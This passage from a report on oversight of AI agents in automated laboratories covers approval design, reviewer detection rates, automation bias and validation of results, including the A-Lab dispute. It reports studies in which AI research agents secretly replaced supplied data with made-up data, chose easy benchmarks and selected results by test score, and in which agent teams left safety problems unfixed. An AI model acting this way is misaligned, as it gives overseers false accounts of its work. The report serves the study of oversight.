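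The proposal draws on interviews with 18 experts from nine companies and one independent consultancy. The experts wanted to explore ideas in plain language but wanted the runs that counted to be stable and repeatable. All of them came through the customer network of Intellegens, the software company where most of the authors work, so they may be more used to machine learning than industrial researchers in general are.

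In this design, the user describes a goal, and the model suggests a procedure from a register of tested ones and prompts the user for any missing values. The software then checks the whole request, including whether each step's output suits the next step, and runs it only if it passes. If the user later changes one setting, the software creates a new request and checks everything again. An approver can see the procedure's name and version and every value in it. The same request goes into the record, so nobody has to work out afterwards which part of a long conversation led to the run.

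LAP would also show how the software interpreted the request. In one example, a scientist asks for a "fine-step" X-ray scan. The software proposes steps of 0.01 degrees and lists this as an assumption, which the scientist or the agent can correct before the instrument moves. If the request is too vague, the software asks for clarification.

The budget change in Toronto shows why the separation matters. The researcher's request led to a new limit with no intermediate version that the software could check or the expert could approve.

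Strict execution limits the system to the procedures in its register, and research on something new is the most likely to need one that isn't there yet. Strickland and colleagues also acknowledge that a request can pass every check and still be scientifically inappropriate. Their examples are computational, and they have not yet measured how a working system performs.

### Actions that the protocol does not mention

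However carefully people write an agent's limits, it will eventually try to do something nobody anticipated. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI system LabOS, would cover such cases with a line in the agent's instructions, according to the biotechnology trade magazine GEN: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." He would also have people judge the risks of actions such as editing a human gene.

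With this rule, nobody has to list every dangerous action in advance. But if it is written only in the model's instructions, like the robot's limits in AutoLabs, it works only if the model follows it. Software can enforce the rule more firmly. The Toronto system kept a list of approved measurement methods and would have blocked any other method the agent tried to use.

The rule also depends on how precise the protocol is. If the protocol says to adjust the temperature "as needed", almost any temperature counts as stated. A protocol that the agent wrote may also state a dangerous step that no person has considered. And the rule covers only actions that the agent adds, so it would not have required approval when AutoLabs left out a cooling step.

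The rule needs one exception, which LAP provides by always allowing emergency stops. Otherwise, an agent would have to ask for permission to stop a run that was going wrong, unless the protocol mentioned stopping.

### How often to ask

The simplest reason to ask for approval less often is speed. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab, the materials laboratory in Berkeley, runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people set the direction. It would lose most of that advantage if a person had to approve each experiment. In Toronto, waiting 20 minutes for approval of each of the 13 unattended submissions would have added more than four hours.

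Fewer requests also leave people more attention for the hard ones. Zhu and colleagues warn that operators tire when a campaign produces many requests, and that signing without reading defeats the purpose of approval. They recommend standing permissions for frequent operations that are costly but not hazardous, so that requests for individual approval are rare enough for people to take seriously. In *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), Cong and colleagues propose that software handle predictable work, such as formatting data and checking instruments, while people decide what to do about ambiguous failures, surprising results and steps with serious consequences.

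Cong compares the scientist's role to choosing the destination of a self-driving car, but in research the destination often changes on the way. *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* describes scientific goals as often incomplete and evolving. Campaign limits are written before the results are known, so they are partly a guess about what will matter.

In one screening project at Google's laboratory, for example, 张 reports that the system identified some molecules as better, but a control experiment showed that they did not recognise their target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better, but approval of the original rules alone would not have covered the experiments that followed.

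An agent can also respect every limit while pursuing a poor objective. In the Toronto experiment, some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but produced little dye. If the approved objective had been to use up as much starting material as possible, the agent could have followed it and recommended the wrong conditions. A mistake in the objective also affects more of the campaign than a bad decision about one step, because every later action relies on the same approval.

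The Toronto campaign was relatively easy to approve in advance because all the samples already existed, so the expert could list every well the agent might touch. An agent that chose what to mix would need limits covering thousands of possible mixtures, some of which might be hazardous even though each ingredient was permitted.

For that kind of work, a laboratory could use one approval for the routine steps and separate approvals for hazardous or irreversible ones. The limits could also include events that pause the campaign, such as an unidentified product, more heat than predicted or repeated failures of the same step. An expiry date would require someone to review the limits even if nothing unusual had happened.

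Several of the companies that Strickland and colleagues interviewed said they built trust gradually, checking results by hand at first and reducing the checks only after the system had behaved consistently. This is reasonable as long as they trust the system only with the kind of work they have checked. After a few campaigns like the one in Toronto, a laboratory might let an agent measure finished samples with little supervision, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent can safely choose what to mix.

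## How reliably human reviewers catch problems

Most of the safeguards described so far depend at some point on a person noticing a problem. But no published study appears to have measured how often experts miss hazards in AI-written protocols. The closest evidence comes from biologists looking for errors in ordinary protocols, pilots and doctors who work with automated advice, and programmers who approve the actions of AI agents.

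### Experts looking for errors

BioLP-bench is a set of biology protocols with deliberate errors, which the reader has to find and correct. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), human experts got 38.4% right. They had at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and practical laboratory experience. The best model at the time, o4-mini, scored 45.1%.

People with doctorates also struggled in a similar test called TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI describes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves and, for each one, made up three cases in which a subtle mistake, such as mixing a sample badly, had spoiled the result. Twelve other scientists with PhDs then tried to identify and correct the mistakes. Most of them scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score.

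These scores may understate how well reviewers catch problems. The test writers chose subtle errors, and a mistake that ruins an experiment is often harmless to people. An experienced chemist might miss a poorly mixed sample but notice a flammable solvent next to a hotplate. On the other hand, the participants knew there was something to find. Someone reviewing an agent's protocols usually doesn't know whether there is an error, and may stop expecting problems after reading a hundred sound protocols.

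Studies that use machine-written protocols mostly treat the expert's opinion as the right answer. For *BioPlanner* (2023), a laboratory scientist checked 100 protocols line by line after a language model had translated them into a simplified computer program, and found that 59 needed no edits. For *LabCompiler* (2026), five reviewers with doctorates audited a sample of protocols with planted defects. Since the experts decided what was correct, neither study could show what the experts had overlooked.

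In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, people gave AI-generated protocols an average of 4.1 out of 5 for qualities that included accuracy and safety instructions. An average rating can be this high even if a rater missed a dangerous step.

### Automation bias

Reviewers may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Researchers have found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks that used older systems without AI. There is also evidence of automation bias in decisions people make with the help of AI, including medical diagnoses. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and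 whether people have to answer for their decisions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two of the experiments. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues showed that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In 2020 another team found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

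Automation bias probably affects laboratory reviewers too, but nobody knows how strongly. A dermatologist can examine the patient's skin and form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Someone reviewing a protocol may have only what the agent wrote, including any false assumptions, which could make the bias stronger. But a reviewer can recalculate a volume or look up a compound, and a laboratory can require them to do so before they see the agent's explanation.

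Automatic checks could make human review less reliable if reviewers misunderstand them. A protocol marked "passed" may have passed only a test of its format and volumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. Listing what the software did not check is a simple way to do this.

### Approving without looking

Programmers who use AI agents make decisions much like approving single steps in a laboratory, but far more often. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

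Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

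The company had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A chemist who could be hurt by a mistake would presumably read more carefully, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate for a laboratory. The decline during a session is more likely to carry over to laboratories, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

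Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, but people do seem to engage more with a plan than with a command. This is an argument for having scientists approve the plan for a whole experimental campaign rather than hundreds of separate steps, provided the plan is detailed enough to reveal a hazard.

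People can also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports had both problems). A short command can look routine but start a long script that the user never sees. In a laboratory, a request to "run protocol 14" would similarly leave out the steps the reviewer needs to check.

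*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. It proposes that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action. Laboratory software could do the same, which would help tired reviewers decide which requests to check more carefully.

### How much there is to review

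The OpenAI and Ginkgo campaign tested about 36,000 mixtures. If a person spent two minutes on each, the review would take

36,000 × 2 minutes = 72,000 minutes = 1,200 hours

A full-time employee works about 350 hours in two months, so a laboratory that ran this many tests in that time would need about three and a half full-time reviewers. Over the six months that the campaign actually took, it would need slightly more than one.

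That may be feasible, but the reviews would probably not be very good. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each mixture reaches the fiftieth in less than two hours, and Anthropic's testers were missing almost everything by their fiftieth request. The same 1,200 hours would allow about two hours for each of the campaign's 580 plates. That seems a better use of the time, since a reviewer who sees the whole plate can compare the mixtures and look for the one that doesn't fit.

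### Hazards that no reviewer sees

A laboratory can reduce reviewers' workload by having software choose which protocols they read, but reviewers can then stop only the hazards in protocols that the software has flagged.

Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 protocols, of which 100 are hazardous. A filter flags 80 of the hazardous protocols and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so the reviewer reads 575, and nobody reads the 20 hazardous protocols that the filter missed. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flagged hazards, they stop 72 and approve 8 by mistake.

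The 90% is generous, given the results above. The table shows what would happen with other rates.

| Flagged hazards the reviewer catches | Stopped | Approved by mistake | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| 38.4%, as for the experts in BioLP-bench | 31 | 49 | 20 |
| 13.6%, as for Anthropic's testers | 11 | 69 | 20 |

The last two rates come from other kinds of task, so they are not forecasts. But they show that the same filter could be part of a fairly good system or a very bad one depending on this rate, which laboratories don't usually measure.

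Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 20 hazards that the filter did not flag. The laboratory could look for them by auditing a random 5% of the 9,425 unflagged protocols, or about 471. On average, this sample would contain one of the 20. The chance that it contains none is about 36% (0.95²⁰), so finding none would be only weak evidence that the filter works.

The audit adds more than 80% to the reviewer's reading, which is a lot of work to stop one hazard. It is mainly useful for measuring how many hazards the filter misses. If the reviewer found four in the sample, the laboratory would have good reason to think the filter was missing far more than 20.

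### Choosing and testing reviewers

*AI and the PI* (2026), which proposes principles for using AI in laboratories, recommends more direct involvement by human experts where errors are hard to detect. It also argues that someone in the laboratory must be able to explain and justify every important result. For protocols, this means choosing reviewers whose expertise fits the work.

A reviewer may need more than training in the same broad field as the protocol. The scientists who took TroubleshootingBench had doctorates, but the protocols depended on practical knowledge that comes from using a particular method. General scientific training doesn't guarantee safety knowledge either, since GPT-4o outscored the human participants on LabSafety Bench's multiple-choice questions. A laboratory would probably do better with a reviewer who has used the technique than with a more senior one who hasn't,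 although no study seems to have compared the two.

A laboratory could use planted test cases to measure how well its reviewers catch problems. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tested the free version of ChatGPT this way, using altered versions of a verified organic chemistry case. The chatbot detected three of the five intended errors when asked neutrally. That is a very small test of an AI, but the design would also suit human reviewers. The test set should include correct cases as well as flawed ones, as in tests of screening software.

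A few test cases are not enough to estimate a reviewer's detection rate reliably. A reviewer who catches the problems in 9 out of 10 cases could have a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to about 78% to 97%. The test cases also need to look like the laboratory's usual work, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

Planting a hazardous protocol to test reviewers would be dangerous if the robots could run it. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text that its testers saw, so approving the command did nothing. Laboratory software would need a similar safeguard that blocks the planted protocol even if the reviewer approves it.

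### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 90% of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of hazards (10% × 10%) will get past both. In the invented laboratory, two reviewers would stop about 79 of the 80 flagged hazards, while one would stop 72.

Human reviewers and automated checks are likely to miss some of the same problems, because some hazards are hard for everyone to see. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, while the check alone stopped 937.

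A second reviewer is more useful if they notice different problems from the first. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared people and language models as readers of cancer research papers. A human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results, and no model found more than one of them. But three of the models found between one and three errors that the person had missed. The models also tended to name the same limitations in a paper, while experts named different ones. The numbers are small, but a person and a model may well catch more problems together than two models would.

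The two reviewers should also work separately at first. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to independently score proposals for AI safety research, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Among judgements the researchers were confident about, estimated agreement rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% afterwards. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread the proposal, and a second reader of a protocol could quickly correct that kind of mistake.

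Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* recommends independent experts who use a fixed scoring guide and record their disagreements. One unresolved objection might be enough reason to delay a hazardous experiment.

### Reconstructing a run

Reviewers can also miss problems because they see too little of what happened. VERID, a Google system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by keeping a detailed digital model of the laboratory, including the contents of each well. It reconstructs every run, matching each line of the protocol's code with video of the robot and the state of the wells at that moment. Scientists can go to a suspicious step, see what the robot did and attach a correction.

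In one test, an agent had to dilute four dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration each time, but measurements showed that each step diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched video from the side of the plate and found a more specific cause. The pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where they picked up dense dye that had settled, and some were pressed so firmly against the plastic that the dye could hardly get out. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dyes by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

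The agent was partly right, because the dye had not mixed properly, but the reason would have been hard to find from the final measurements alone. In another test, an agent traced a different pipetting error without help by designing extra experiments. So the person's advantage in the first case may have come largely from the video.

These tests used only dyes and water, and Delley and colleagues did not measure how many problems reviewers find with or without the reconstructions. A reconstruction also comes too late to prevent an accident in the run it records, but it could prevent a later one and would make near misses much easier to review.

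### AI reviewers

Software could read every protocol, so hazards would no longer be missed because nobody had looked. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 2,649 short biological protocols, about half of which contained errors. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each caught about 75% of the flawed protocols but wrongly flagged 43% and 50% of the sound ones. BioPRM, a much smaller model that the team trained for the task, caught 79.6% and wrongly flagged 9.4%.

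At these rates, GPT-6-luna would wrongly flag about 4,200 safe protocols in the invented laboratory, and BioPRM about 930. BioPRM could therefore be used as a filter, while GPT-6-luna would send the human reviewer nearly half of all protocols.

BioPRM had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of artificial errors that the test contained. Shao and colleagues have not yet tested it on natural errors or on protocols with more than seven steps. It found only 49% of the steps that relied on something an earlier step should have provided but had not, the kind of error that results when an agent leaves a step out. Shao and colleagues present BioPRM as support for expert review. Their test measured whether protocols were correct, not whether they were dangerous.

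Two other studies offer evidence about AI reviewers, although neither tested laboratory protocols. TASTE measures whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

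The gap is uncertain because each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points. The team also kept only pairs on which researchers had a clear and confident preference, so people would probably agree less often on ordinary proposals. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each *TASTE* proposal, and thought the models had also had too few resources to give a considered opinion.

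The TASTE result is most relevant to decisions about whether an experiment is worth running. The AI reviewer in the Ginkgo campaign helped little with a similar judgement. Finding a wrong temperature is a different task with a checkable answer, and a model could be good at it while having poor scientific taste.

Adding more AI reviewers may not make up for the weaknesses of one, since Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents don't reliably do better than single agents. They compared single agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers) on two software tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to find nearly all the cases and keep costs low, but could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs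 found 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. In the other task, recommending news articles, the gap was only 3 points with the same model.

The researchers tried having programmers check each other's work, having separate reviewers check it, and having the manager approve everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Much of the problem in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one.

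The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. A version of this also worked best when Srinivasan and colleagues had teams write consulting proposals. All the agents were Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

Psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in people, so human reviewers may also be prone to it. If a chemist, a safety officer and an AI each check part of a protocol, each may assume that another has considered how the parts fit together. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving one named person the whole protocol, the results of the other checks and the authority to stop the run.

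## Validating results before anyone relies on them

An experiment can pass every check described so far and still give a false result. A robot can follow a sound protocol safely while the instrument measures a contaminated sample, or the software analyzes a good measurement incorrectly. In a conventional laboratory, a scientist usually looks at a result before planning the next experiment, but the software in a self-driving laboratory may act on a result before a scientist has looked at it.

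### How a false result affects later experiments

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, relies on software to judge whether it has made the compound it was aiming for. Robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and measure the product. Software then estimates how much of the product is the target compound. If the estimate is more than half, A-Lab has reached its goal for that compound. If not, another program proposes a new recipe.

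The software also records which ingredients reacted and what they formed. When a new recipe would lead only to products that A-Lab has seen before, the software skips it, which can cut the number of recipes to try by up to 80%. But a wrong entry could make A-Lab skip a recipe that would have worked, and then nobody would run the experiment that might have exposed the mistake.

Errors can also spread to other laboratories. Helix (2026) reports that data on newly made crystals goes back into the Materials Project, an open database of known and predicted crystals that researchers use to train prediction programs. A misidentified crystal could therefore distort the predictions of people who had no part in the original experiment.

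Even a low error rate matters when results build on one another. If each result has a 5% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that ten results are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in Nature in November 2023, reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

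The evidence came from X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powdered crystal in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a compound, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjust the details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A-Lab's software automated this process, called Rietveld refinement.

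Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on X that many of the fits were poor. He told the technology news site VentureBeat that some of the models were "utterly, completely different" from the data (*AI meets materials science*). Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then joined him for a full re-analysis, published in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

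Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements by tracing the plots in the A-Lab paper's supplementary files. They acknowledge that their data were lower in quality than the originals and that others might improve on their fits. They examined 43 compounds, including two that A-Lab's staff had made by reheating samples by hand. For 36 of these, the A-Lab team had reported that the target made up more than half of the sample. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36.

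| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern was a very poor fit to the measurement | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing in the data supported the arrangement of atoms that would have made the compound new | 24 |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common error concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, two metals alternate in a fixed pattern, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because its calculations can't represent a position shared by two kinds of atom. A-Lab was therefore often trying to make the ordered version of a compound that chemists already knew in its disordered form. Leeman and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably the known, disordered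 versions. Five of them are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

For one compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the data could distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one. The ordered version would produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has no such peak. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material has to check that the prediction fits the measurement and also test whether known materials explain it just as well.

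The software was only partly responsible for this. When the A-Lab team suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one, which led to the second error in the table. Neither the people involved in the analysis nor Nature's reviewers stopped the claim of novelty from being published.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he posted additional data and argued that it confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement but wrote that the aim was to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim is reasonable for a demonstration, but anyone planning to use the list of compounds needed the better analysis.

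Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal. She told Chemistry World that until software can handle disorder, a knowledgeable person has to work out what the laboratory actually made.

In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed this work. They now claim 36 compounds out of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 that the critics examined.) They also removed "novel" from the title and noted that other researchers had previously reported the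 same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

The two sides still use different standards. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, A-Lab is fairly good at making requested compounds. The critics asked whether A-Lab had discovered anything, and the corrected paper no longer claims that it did. It took more than two years to correct the scientific record of A-Lab's 17-day run.

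### Four faults in AI-run research

A-Lab's software made most of its mistakes when interpreting measurements. Some AI agents also choose the test, how to score it and which results to report, so they can reach false conclusions in other ways. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that do machine-learning research entirely on computers and write papers about it.

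The researchers invented a puzzle so that the answers could not have been in either system's training data. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each had to choose four of 20 benchmark datasets on which to test their methods. The datasets ranged from easy to very hard and were listed in random order under random names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Easy datasets made up 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not.

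**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test data gets into training. To detect it, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. If a program had learned the rule without leakage, its predictions would not match the wrong labels, so it could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 scored at least 97% in four of its 20 runs.

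The two systems had instead replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and their papers did not always mention it. Neither had looked at the test answers. Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a talk about the study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that they did look at test data during training, but the published results do not support this. The undisclosed substitution is serious on its own, because a reader would have seen a perfect score on a test where nobody could honestly get one.

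**Misuse of metrics.** Luo and colleagues tested whether AI systems would misuse metrics by reporting only the higher score. They offered two equally valid metrics and altered the test data so that one gave a lower score. They found no sign of this misuse. Instead, the order of the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory. In all 20 runs where one particular metric was listed first, it reported only that metric, including the ten runs where that metric gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both requested metrics with something else in 16 of its 40 runs.

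**Selection after the fact.** For the last test, the researchers took five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst, and swapped their test scores so that the worst version showed the best one. They left the training and validation scores, which should decide the choice, unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

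Selecting by test score is a problem because some scores are high by luck. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Similarly, when a laboratory tests thousands of mixtures and reports the best one, that mixture's score probably includes some luck, so Ginkgo's staff had good reason to retest the best mixtures from the GPT-5 campaign.

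All four faults are hard to spot in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for them in a set of projects, half of which contained a fault. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a person would still have to review what it flagged. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand. Both research systems are also now old, and newer ones may have different weaknesses. Seeing the logs will probably still help, because papers rarely mention discarded attempts.

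### Silent failures at the bench

Laboratory work can also go wrong without setting off an alarm, even though the instruments are in range, the robots finish every step, and the data look normal. Experiments run by people have always had this problem too.

In 2009 a research group thought clumps of amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, were breaking apart, when they were actually sticking to the plates and centrifuge tubes. The Scientist's *Mea Culpa Retractions* reports that the group leader needed almost a year to work this out and convince the trainees who had done the experiments. Automated laboratories use the same kinds of plates and tubes in much larger numbers.

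In a more recent case, members of Greer's laboratory who had not worked on the original study of a magnetic material could not find the component that was supposed to make related materials magnetic (Retraction Watch, *‘Cosmic magnet’ study retracted after cleaning agent wipes away results*, 2025). They then tested a new batch made in another laboratory and a sample of the original material, and found the component in neither.

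Controls are samples for which the experimenter knows what the result should be. Each kind of silent failure needs a different one.

| Failure | How it can mislead | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Residue produces a signal that seems to come from the sample | Blanks, which go through every step without the ingredient under test |
| Instrument drift | Readings rise or fall slowly, like a real trend | The same reference sample, measured at regular intervals |
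| Sample mix-up | A correct measurement ends up under the wrong name | Known samples in an uneven pattern, so that a plate loaded backwards looks wrong |
| Material stuck to the container | A substance seems to have broken down or disappeared | A check of how much material is left, or a repeat in a different container |

Drift is especially misleading when the agent chooses the order of the samples. Suppose a detector's readings rise by 1% every ten samples, and an agent tests 100 samples from the coolest to the hottest. Even if temperature had no effect, the last readings would be about 10% higher than the first, and the agent could conclude that heat improves the result. Testing the samples in random order would largely prevent this.

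*The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a forum post, points out that high-throughput equipment can add to contamination when it switches between materials and carries traces of one into the next. Testing more copies of a sample won't necessarily help, because four wells filled from the same contaminated bottle will give matching results. In the Ginkgo campaign, wells that should have matched gave different results, so staff at least knew that something was wrong.

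An agent with a limited budget may also skip controls. A blank should show nothing, so it does little to help an optimisation program find a better mixture. People who approve a campaign could reserve part of the budget for controls and decide in advance which control readings would make the software reject a run. Otherwise the agent could get a bad control reading and continue anyway.

### Generated designs and database searches

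An AI model can also propose new things to make, such as proteins that should bind to a particular target. Each design is only a prediction until a laboratory tests it. Suppose that 11% of a model's designs bind.

An 11% success rate can be very useful to a laboratory that can test many designs. If every design had the same independent chance of success, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. But someone who relied on a single untested design would be wrong about eight times out of nine.

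The tests need checking too. Suppose 110 of 1,000 designed proteins bind their target, and a test detects 90% of the binders but also gives a positive result for 2% of the others. There would be positive results for 99 binders and about 18 non-binders, so roughly 15% of the apparent successes would be wrong. A second test that works on a different principle could remove most of these false positives. It takes another experiment to find out whether a protein that binds also does something useful, such as blocking its target.

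An agent can also search a database for candidates, and might find a set of bacterial genes that resembles a known enzyme system. The resemblance is a reason to run experiments, and only experiments can establish what the enzymes do.

How far people guided the search also matters, especially if another group reports the same system. Two independent findings support each other, but the second adds much less if information passed between the groups, even by accident. A complete record of the search could help outsiders judge whether the findings were independent. It would need to include the instructions people gave, the databases the agents used, the candidates they rejected and who picked this one.

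### What expert validation should include

An expert needs the measurements as the instrument recorded them, in a file that other software can open. Leeman and colleagues had to work from traced plots, which made their analysis slower and easier to dispute. The file should also include failed and discarded runs, because without them the expert can't tell whether results were selected after the fact. Ideally, the expert analyses the data before reading the agent's conclusion and looks for other explanations of the measurements. For A-Lab, that would have meant checking each pattern against known compounds, including disordered ones.

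The results of the controls should come with the data. The expert needs to know whether the blanks were clean, whether the reference sample gave the same reading at the end as at the beginning, and whether anyone changed the rules for rejecting a run after seeing the results.

Independent replication is harder and more expensive. Repeating an experiment on the same robot with the same bottles mainly shows that the result is repeatable, and a contaminated bottle could produce the same error each time. A better replication changes whatever might have caused an error, such as the batch, the instrument, the method or the people. The chemists in the Toronto study did some of this when they made a pure sample of the dye and compared its signals with those from the agent's experiment.

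Having a different person repeat an experiment can matter as much as using different equipment. In 2017 the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak retracted a paper about copying RNA after a colleague repeated the work more carefully and got a different result. Szostak said his team had been "totally blinded by our belief", according to Retraction Watch's *“Definitely embarrassing:” Nobel Laureate retracts non-reproducible paper in Nature journal* (2017). An AI agent may not believe in a hypothesis as Szostak's team did, but The AI Scientist v2's tendency to favor flattering test scores could have much the same effect.

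No laboratory can replicate every result. A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, too many for an expert to validate each one properly. It seems reasonable to run automatic controls on every experiment and save expert validation for results that would change the direction of a campaign, enter a shared database or appear in a publication. Until an expert has validated a result, the software could mark it as provisional and track every later decision that relied on it. If the result turned out to be false, the laboratory would know which experiments to repeat and which skipped recipes to try.

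The record of decisions should identify which person or agent chose the goal, selected the samples, changed the analysis and decided what to report, since both people and agents can be wrong. In the A-Lab case, such a record would have shown when a person had replaced a predicted structure with a disordered one. For an agent, the record must also include the logs and code.

Finally, a named person should answer for the claim, because an AI agent can draft a retraction but has no grant or reputation to lose. This person needs enough time and expertise to check the evidence and the authority to withhold the result, and must act if the result later fails. When the magnetic material did not hold up, Greer contacted the journal to retract the paper, turned down a European Union grant to develop the material and stopped pursuing a patent.

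It may become harder to find people who can validate results well. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) warn that young scientists who work only with self-driving laboratories may never learn how an instrument behaves when something is slightly wrong, and that experienced ones may forget. This is their opinion, and they have not measured it. A laboratory could reduce the risk by having its scientists repeat some important experiments by hand, which would also give it some of the replications it needs.

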